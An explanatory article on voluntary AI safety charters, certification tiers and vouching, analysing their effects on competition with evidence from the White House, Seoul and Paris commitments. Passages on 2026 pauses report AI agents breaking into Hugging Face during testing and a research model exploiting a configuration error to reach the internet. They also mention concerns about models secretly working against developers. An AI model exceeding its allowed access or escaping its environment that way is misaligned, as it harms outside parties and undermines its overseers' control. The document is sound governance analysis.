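# Voluntary safety charters and certification tiers for AI developers, and their effects on competition

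## What safety charters, tiers and sponsorship are

A voluntary safety charter is a published set of safety principles or duties that several organisations accept though no law requires it. In artificial intelligence, these organisations are mostly developers, the companies that train AI models. The charters that draw the most attention concern frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable at the time. Some charters are just a signed page of principles. Others have entry conditions, graded levels, inspectors and a list of companies that fund the scheme. Supporters expect such a scheme to show customers and governments which developers are careful. Critics suspect that it mostly rewards companies for being large and early, or that it makes no difference.

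### Why anyone wants a badge

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models that summarise patient notes. Both developers state that they tested thoroughly. The hospital can try each model for a month and find out how well it summarises. It cannot find out how many weeks of testing came before release, what the testers found, or whether a manager overruled them. A regulator without powers of inspection is in much the same position. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call such features "Potemkin attributes": nobody can identify them without inside information. (Bias is a little easier. Outsiders can detect it, but only from many observations or at great cost.)

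*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard economic account of the hospital's problem, using second-hand cars. In its example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at a single price, p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, which makes the average quality on offer p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at three quarters of p, and so refuses to pay p. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market and the average falls again, until no cars sell.

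That is an extreme case, since AI companies do sell their products, but a milder version is relevant here. If customers pay the same for a thoroughly tested model and a hastily tested one, the thorough developer bears a cost that its rival avoids. Akerlof listed the usual remedies, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates such as diplomas, all of which let buyers distinguish goods that used to look alike.

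*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on how much a badge would help AI's customers. Participants completed three tasks over ten rounds and could hand decisions to an AI system from a pool that contained some bad ones. Without any information, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy score, while still hiding a second score for data quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the bad systems. Even with full information, participants handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. A crude signal can therefore help considerably, but the one in the experiment was honest by design, and Erlei and colleagues note that real providers have reason to reveal favorable information and hide the rest.

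Developers have their own reasons to want a shared badge. A careful developer wants credit for its care, but it also has to worry about the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, with most of the cost falling on its competitors. Even rivals who distrust one another may therefore want a standard that binds them all.

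### The vocabulary

Endorsement is a signatory's public support for a charter, and it may carry no duty that anyone checks. For example, King Charles and several AI companies presented a set of principles in December 2026 that do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Certification goes further. Cihon and colleagues define it broadly, as a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria. They include self-certification but warn about its conflict of interest. Only a narrower kind is much use to the hospital, in which a body other than the developer declares that the developer meets a stated standard. The certifying body can do the examining itself or rely on an external auditor, an outside organisation that examines whether a developer does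 what it has promised.

A tier is one of several graded levels in a scheme, each with its own requirements and its own badge or rights. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash find that every voluntary club faces a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. Easing that tension is one reason to have tiers, since a scheme can attract companies with an easy bottom tier and still keep its top badge worth having by making that tier hard to reach.

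Sponsorship has two senses that people easily confuse. An existing member may recommend an applicant for admission, staking some of its own reputation on the applicant; "vouching" is a clearer word for this. In paid sponsorship, a company funds the scheme in return for visibility, votes or seats, and may gain influence over rules that it and its competitors will have to meet. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* also uses "sponsor" for the organisation that runs a voluntary programme, which is more clearly called the "operator".

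Suppose twenty developers sign an invented charter, the Lakeside Charter, and promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Eleven only endorse the charter, and nobody inspects them. The other nine seek certification from the charter's operator. Bronze requires a published test report. Silver requires an external auditor to read the test records behind the report, and Gold requires the auditor to watch the tests and return every six months. New applicants need letters from two certified members (vouching). Four large developers each pay $2 million a year for their logos on the website and seats on the committee that writes the Gold requirements (paid sponsorship). A hospital group then decides to buy only from members at Silver or above, and a legislature grants Gold members a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that meet a named standard.

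A start-up with excellent tests would still lose the hospital group's business if it had no member to sponsor it and could not afford an auditor. That loss would have little to do with the safety of its models. Incumbents are the companies that were already established when Lakeside wrote its rules. An incumbency effect is any advantage the scheme gives them over newer or smaller firms for reasons other than safety.

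### Promises made alone and promises made together

Frontier developers also make safety promises individually, usually in documents called safety frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two main parts of these frameworks. The company first specifies which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to continue with unless it adds safeguards. It then commits to adding those safeguards if a model reaches that level, or to halting further development and release if the safeguards look insufficient. The two kinds of promise differ on five points.

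| | A company's own safety framework | A shared charter with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The company | The members or the operator, perhaps with paying sponsors |
| Who can change it | The company, when it chooses | The members or the operator, under the charter's procedure |
| Who checks it | The company's staff and board, plus any outsiders it invites | Anyone from the member itself to an external auditor, depending on the tier |
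| What a breach costs | Reputation, and whatever a law or contract adds | The same, plus possible loss of a tier or of membership |
| Who is left out | No developer, since any company can write one; outsiders have no vote on it | Developers that cannot meet the conditions, pay the costs or find someone to vouch for them |

The sharpest difference is probably who can change the text. In April 2025, OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuasion out of its framework and into other policies (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August 2026 it was rewriting the document again as its models approached or crossed thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Neither change proves bad faith, and the second came with tougher safeguards, but OpenAI could make both on its own authority. A charter member has to persuade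 the other members first, which makes it harder to weaken the text quietly or to strengthen it quickly.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review its risk decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Such a system can constrain a company. The same document describes how OpenAI paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders can't confirm that the rules constrained the company every time they should have. Pistillo collects complaints that frameworks are too vague for outsiders to check this. For instance, one OpenAI threshold depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable observers could disagree about what that covers. Frameworks also differ so much between companies that they are hard to compare.

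Having several signatories doesn't by itself solve this problem for a charter. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the 2023 White House commitments as self-regulation, and argues that companies which are also the only standard-setters cannot supply the independent authority that credible certification needs. The paper deliberately leaves aside consortia that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, so its argument is a much stronger objection to Lakeside's Bronze than to its Gold. The two forms can also be combined. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, the signatory companies (16, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*) jointly promised that each would publish its own framework.

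### Adverse selection and moral hazard

A shared scheme can go wrong when it admits members or after they join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of a chemical industry programme, summarises both problems.

Adverse selection occurs when developers join the scheme. If the scheme cannot keep bad performers out, they may join to disguise their record. A developer with a history of rushed releases gains more from a Bronze badge than one that everybody already trusts, so a badge with weak checks appeals most to developers with poor records.

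Moral hazard is the risk that a member reduces its safety efforts after being admitted. If nobody can monitor and enforce compliance, a member can appear to meet the requirements without doing the work. A developer might earn Silver honestly and then, with the next audit two years away, cut its testing team in half. According to Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a firm decides whether to join and then separately decides whether to follow the rules or shirk, and the second decision probably depends on monitoring and enforcement.

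Strict admission does not stop a member from relaxing its safety practices after joining. Vouching helps with admission decisions if members know the applicant well, but it discourages later lapses only if the member that vouched loses something when the newcomer misbehaves. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment, independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. They also caution that if assessment is too burdensome, applicants that would pass may not apply.

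A common standard with weak checks can even leave outsiders worse informed than no standard. King and Lenox argue that without one, companies would respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, which would help outsiders tell one type of company from another. A common badge can act as a "smoke screen" that makes them look alike. After an accident, a member can also cite its membership as evidence that it took the usual care.

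If Lakeside's members have more safety failures than non-members, careless developers may have joined, or careful ones may have joined and then relaxed. Distinguishing these two problems requires records of the same companies from before and after they joined, not data from a single point in time.

### Three accounts of what entry conditions do

On the most favourable account, entry conditions screen for quality. Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, observed in his speech *Self Regulation and Antitrust* (1998) that professional associations often exclude unqualified applicants to assure the public of a minimum level of competence. Club theory explains why good companies would accept the burden of joining and then keeping the rules: Potoski and Prakash describe a badge as a benefit that only members enjoy. Game theory offers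 some formal support as well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between developers who can either go their own way or enter binding agreements to act safely. The agreements lead to socially good outcomes in every short-race scenario the model covers, provided that peers or an institution punish those who break their pledge, which is a lot to assume about a real charter.

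If the screening account is right, admitted developers were already safer than rejected ones on some measure the scheme does not control, and a rejected developer gets in once it fixes the fault. A scheme could sort developers perfectly without changing anyone's conduct, and the hospital would still learn something from the badge. Potoski and Prakash set a harder test for a voluntary programme, which is whether joining makes members perform better than they otherwise would have, and this needs separate evidence from that for sorting.

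The second account is that entry conditions protect incumbents. Pitofsky gave it equal weight, arguing that self-regulation offers companies a chance, often out of public sight, to damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market. Akerlof had a related worry in 1970, that the private institutions that arise to solve the problem of hidden quality can become concentrations of power. Metzger, in a working paper for the same agency, modelled markets with hidden quality and concluded that even there a minimum quality standard may or may not benefit society.

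This account would be supported if equally safe newcomers failed to get in, or if the cost of meeting the requirements depended more on a company's size and connections than on the danger of its models. The effect on firms left out also matters. Pitofsky noted that legal challenges by companies that fail to get certified almost always fail, especially when the company can still compete without certification. Exclusive certification does little harm if no customers ask for it.

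On the third account, the scheme changes nothing. Companies commit to what they were already doing, or sign and ignore the commitments, which Cihon and colleagues discuss as "ethics washing". They also describe a subtler failure, in which members meet the criteria but the criteria don't advance the goal. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expected voluntary certification of frontier AI to help somewhat but to be insufficient without government enforcement. King and Lenox set out the opposing case that a scheme without formal penalties can still work, because members shame laggards, absorb new norms and copy one another's better methods.

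If the third account is right, joining should not change the trend in members' safety records, which should match the trend for similar non-members. Customers should also treat members and non-members alike. A scheme that has never refused, demoted or expelled anyone would fit this account too, but that is weaker evidence, since fear of expulsion might be what makes members comply. Universal membership is also ambiguous. The badge then can't distinguish one developer from another, as Potoski and Prakash point out for clubs in general, but the standard might still keep every developer at or above a minimum level of safety.

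Screening and protection are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the obvious evidence fits both. If Lakeside's Gold members are all large, the reason may be that large companies wrote the rules or that safety work is expensive. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues adopted certification more substantively because they had the resources to do so. The number of large members is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and a change in the rules would be more informative. Suppose Lakeside dropped the letters of recommendation and paid small applicants' audit costs, but kept the same safety requirements. If the newcomers then passed their audits about as often as the old members, the letters and costs had been keeping out competitors. If they failed much more often, the old conditions had been doing some screening, though imperfectly.

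## What AI companies did after making voluntary promises

Since 2023, AI companies have made several promises of the simplest kind, with no entry conditions, tiers, auditor or penalty. How well they kept these promises is the baseline for judging whether a stricter charter works better.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to test their own models for weaknesses by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about dangers, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, support research on risks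 to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The wording left companies a lot of discretion, and neither the July nor the September version assigned anyone to check compliance. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a signatory whose new model trailed the leader's did not have to red-team it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which gave companies behind the leader some duties too.

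### Scoring the sixteen signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gathered what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its own documents showed it had met, and nothing if the documents fell short or the researchers couldn't find any. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

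The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

These scores don't mean that companies broke about half of their promises, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and scored badly. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Companies also earned points for things they would probably have done anyway, such as reporting what their models could do. All sixteen did this, and it's hard to imagine a company selling a model without it. Nobody knows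 what the same companies would have scored on average without the commitments.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%, partly because half of them made no models that generate audio or images and so met most of the indicators by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

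Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results, because Palantir has zero in one place and full marks in another. At least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a full public account of their defences could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

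The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme only works if outsiders have heard of it. The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Several companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and the researchers didn't always agree with them. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as "information sharing", but the researchers counted only information beyond what a company makes public. Companies are likely to make similar claims under any charter whose lowest tier relies on self-certification.

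### Why the forum's members scored higher

The top six places went to the six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body mentioned earlier. They averaged 74.4% and the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. This is one of the few comparisons available between members and non-members of an AI safety club, so it is worth taking apart. The scores that Wang and colleagues published for each company give these averages:

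| Commitment | Six forum members | Ten other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% |
| Information sharing | 83% | 35% |
| Security of model weights | 44% | 10% (0% without Palantir's disputed marks) |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
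| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 88% |

Members may have scored higher because developers at the frontier get the most attention and so publish more. This fits the scores better than the idea that large companies publish more, since Apple came last and Nvidia scored 50%, while Anthropic, far smaller than either, came second. The row on public reporting, where publishing is the promised conduct, offers some support. Members did better there, and the same habit must have helped them on the other rows. But it can't easily explain the 65-point gap on rewards for outsiders, since any company with such a scheme has a reason to advertise it.

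Joining the forum may have helped companies keep commitments like these, since it has published technical reports partly for that purpose. Membership also raised scores directly. Seven companies earned the indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, mostly because they were in this one. Dropping that indicator and the related one for sharing information with other companies only shrinks the gap between members and non-members from about 34 points to about 30.

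Companies that had been in the forum longer scored higher. The four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set it up in July 2023 and averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and scored 67% each. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the founders may also have been the keenest to begin with. Scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined would help to settle this, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

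The remaining explanation is that the forum let in better companies. Nobody admitted the founders, but the forum's entry criteria could have screened Amazon and Meta. Membership was also limited to frontier developers, the kind of company the White House had in mind when it wrote its commitments. Wang and colleagues themselves complain that a duty to guard model weights makes little sense for companies that largely don't develop models. A low score can therefore reflect a company's line of business as well as a lack of care.

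The date of signing doesn't separate these explanations either, because the July 2023 signatories were the six forum members plus Inflection. The July group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, which never joined the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. This hints that signing early wasn't what mattered, though it is only one company.

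Selection by line of business probably explains most of the gap, and fuller disclosure explains some of it. The effect of membership itself is still unknown. In 2024, the hospital in the earlier example could still have used forum membership as a clue to which developers could document their safety work, but not as evidence that the forum had made any of them safer.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

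A promise to publish a document is much easier to check. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in France. The text of the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets no penalty for missing that deadline. The signatories also promised in it not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

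Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve have published a framework and eight have not, according to a June 2026 copy of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM, which only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out.

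The number of companies with published frameworks has hardly changed since the deadline. METR still listed Nvidia as a non-publisher in March 2025, but Nvidia had published a framework by December. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, also credits Zhipu (now called z.AI) with a published framework, which would bring the total to thirteen.

All six forum members from the scoring study published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories by METR's count. Measuring conduct through publications can't explain this gap, because the companies had promised to publish. But the effect of forum membership is still hard to separate from that of line of business, since companies with the most capable models had the most obvious need for a framework.

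The joint promise seems to have had some effect. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that have published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025, the year of the deadline. An earlier promise that required companies to give access to their models went worse. At the first of these summits, in Britain in 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

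Much less is known about whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, but relies on the companies' own survey answers. It lists OpenAI's and z.AI's as in progress, and finds the extent of implementation unclear at Google DeepMind and Meta.

The vague drafting that Pistillo criticised makes the question harder to answer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and also found them vague. The frameworks scored low, though the researchers acknowledge that this may be natural in a field with so little practice to draw on.

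### Promises that depend on rivals

The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and two of the leading developers have since made parts of their policies depend on competitors. OpenAI did so first, with an April 2025 framework that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the company's list of changes failed to mention that it no longer required safety tests of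 fine-tuned models, which have had extra training after the main run.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A serious argument for such clauses is that if a careless rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a careful company that stops gives up its position and may prevent very little harm. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company has more influence over others' safety practices when it leads the field. But promises with these clauses stop holding when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut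 corners.

This is the strongest argument for a shared charter over separate policies, since a company loses less by stopping if its rivals must stop too. But the charter would have to include the company's main rivals. Two of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's table, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed the Seoul commitments.

The new Anthropic policy relies more on a roadmap of dated goals. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic set the goal in February with a target of January 2027 and declared it complete in October 2026. Outsiders can track the goals because Anthropic archives old versions of them. However,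 Anthropic decides whether it has met them, and a research goal does not commit it to stop if the research fails.

### What made companies stop in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or delayed work during 2026. Only one of these decisions clearly followed from a threshold in a written policy.

OpenAI's written framework seems to have worked as intended in the case of a model called Astra. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High dangerous capability, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. It kept a significant number of Astra workloads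 on hold until it had upgraded the environments they ran in. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

The wider pause that month had more than one cause. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI stopped research workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security attributes the pause to both the break-in and the possible Critical rating. The two came so close together that it is impossible to tell whether the rating alone would have led to the pause. The break-in also showed a weakness in the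 policy, because the main requirement at the High level concerns safeguards before release, and these agents did their damage during internal testing.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many websites use. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities.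 OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised about unauthorised behaviour, and mentions neither a threshold nor a particular accident. It may be the most encouraging case of the year, because the company apparently acted on a warning before the public was harmed. But outsiders can't predict this kind of decision from a written policy.

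In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic took these steps before writing the policy that might have required them, a framework on the speed of AI development that was still some weeks away (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

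Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February but chose to delay in November anyway. Customers and rivals can infer little about future delays from this one, since Anthropic can end a voluntary delay or decline to repeat it whenever it likes, even if one reads the decision as evidence that written pledges matter less than the people in charge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company's record in general, and thinks it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

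### Matching pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. These pledges went well beyond the Seoul commitments, which asked companies only to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all". The pledges came after the Hugging Face break-in and public warnings from researchers leaving Anthropic, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). No written policy seems to have prompted them.

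Amodei expects one company's pledge to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and he sees similar effects with customers and the media. Mowshowitz objects that this strategy requires Anthropic to race towards more powerful AI, and that the standards it aims for are still far too low.

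Altman's quick reply fits Amodei's theory fairly well, but the events of the next two months fit it less well because the two companies gave evaluators quite different access.

By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest level.

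Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first named evaluator also drew criticism. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

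OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has a specific job. Apollo, for instance, examines whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

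Critics soon compared this with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the staff messaging tool. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

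Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, a later and weaker promise that several companies made together, and did not mention Altman's pledge. This case counts against the expectation that shared promises are stricter than individual ones, since the shared promise gave OpenAI an easier commitment to cite.

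It isn't clear how voluntary the programme was. Mowshowitz thinks nobody forced OpenAI into it. ITPro thinks political pressure did, and notes that California sued the company in the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control.

The restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than the missing Slack access. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could have generous formal access and still not hear about problems that employees already know of.

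## How a developer gets in: signing, criteria and vouching

The operator of a charter can accept every company that signs, test applicants against written criteria, or ask existing members to vouch for them. A charter that accepts every company can select careful developers only if careless ones choose not to sign.

### Charters that only need a signature

CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity companies, launched an AI Charter in 2026. The charter is for firms that use AI in services such as penetration testing (attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses), not for the developers of the models. In June, *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter* (Simpson, 2026) announced about 60 signatories from 15 countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* later reported 73, or 10% of CREST's members.

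The charter has nine principles, some of them demanding. A firm that followed them all would tell clients whenever it used AI, disclose whether client data would train models, and keep records that an auditor could trace. It would also give qualified staff the final say over the AI's work and prepare a fallback in case the AI failed.

But a signatory promises much less than this. According to CREST, signatories agree to "publicly support" the principles by recognising them as a practical foundation and by helping to shape trusted services. A firm with chaotic records could arguably sign and still keep that promise. Infosecurity Magazine describes the same principles as things that firms "must" do, so a client who read only the news coverage could overestimate what a signature means. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, seems aware of the problem. He told the magazine that it was "absolutely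 critical" to move quickly to standards that outsiders can assess.

The founding signatories were all CREST members already, so a client can still rely on whatever CREST checked when it admitted them, but the charter doesn't add another check. A missing signature is equally hard to interpret. CREST found that 69% of cybersecurity providers use AI in their daily work, which suggests that many members that didn't sign use it too. Those members may be careless, or they may not have got round to signing.

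The Paris call of November 2026 applies to the developers themselves. It came out of a meeting of about 50 people hosted by President Macron of France. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the fullest text. In it, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

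The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outside evaluators no access today could argue that this is its existing practice. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country that has no such standards.

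Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the call has no shared risk limits, so the companies have not agreed on a level of danger at which they would all stop. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a similar complaint in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* He did not object to the content but argued that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow up. The safety organisations SaferAI and LawZero, the latter founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, nevertheless endorsed the call.

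It isn't entirely clear who signed the Paris call, or which text they signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, published a day later, lists nine governments but only nine companies, with Sakana AI missing. The call stayed open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments, but neither the Canadian nor the Dutch government explains Sakana's absence. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not. These discrepancies are small, but a charter with a formal admission procedure would normally have one text and one list of members.

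The list of Paris signatories is a poor guide to which developers are careful. Of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Google and Meta among the absentees, along with the American and Chinese governments. Yet Google and Meta had both published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, while Mistral, which signed the Paris call, had not done so by June 2026. A hospital that treated the Paris signature as a mark of care would have preferred Mistral to Google. Publishing a framework doesn't make a company safe, but the Paris signatories didn't have to show that they had kept their last promise before signing.

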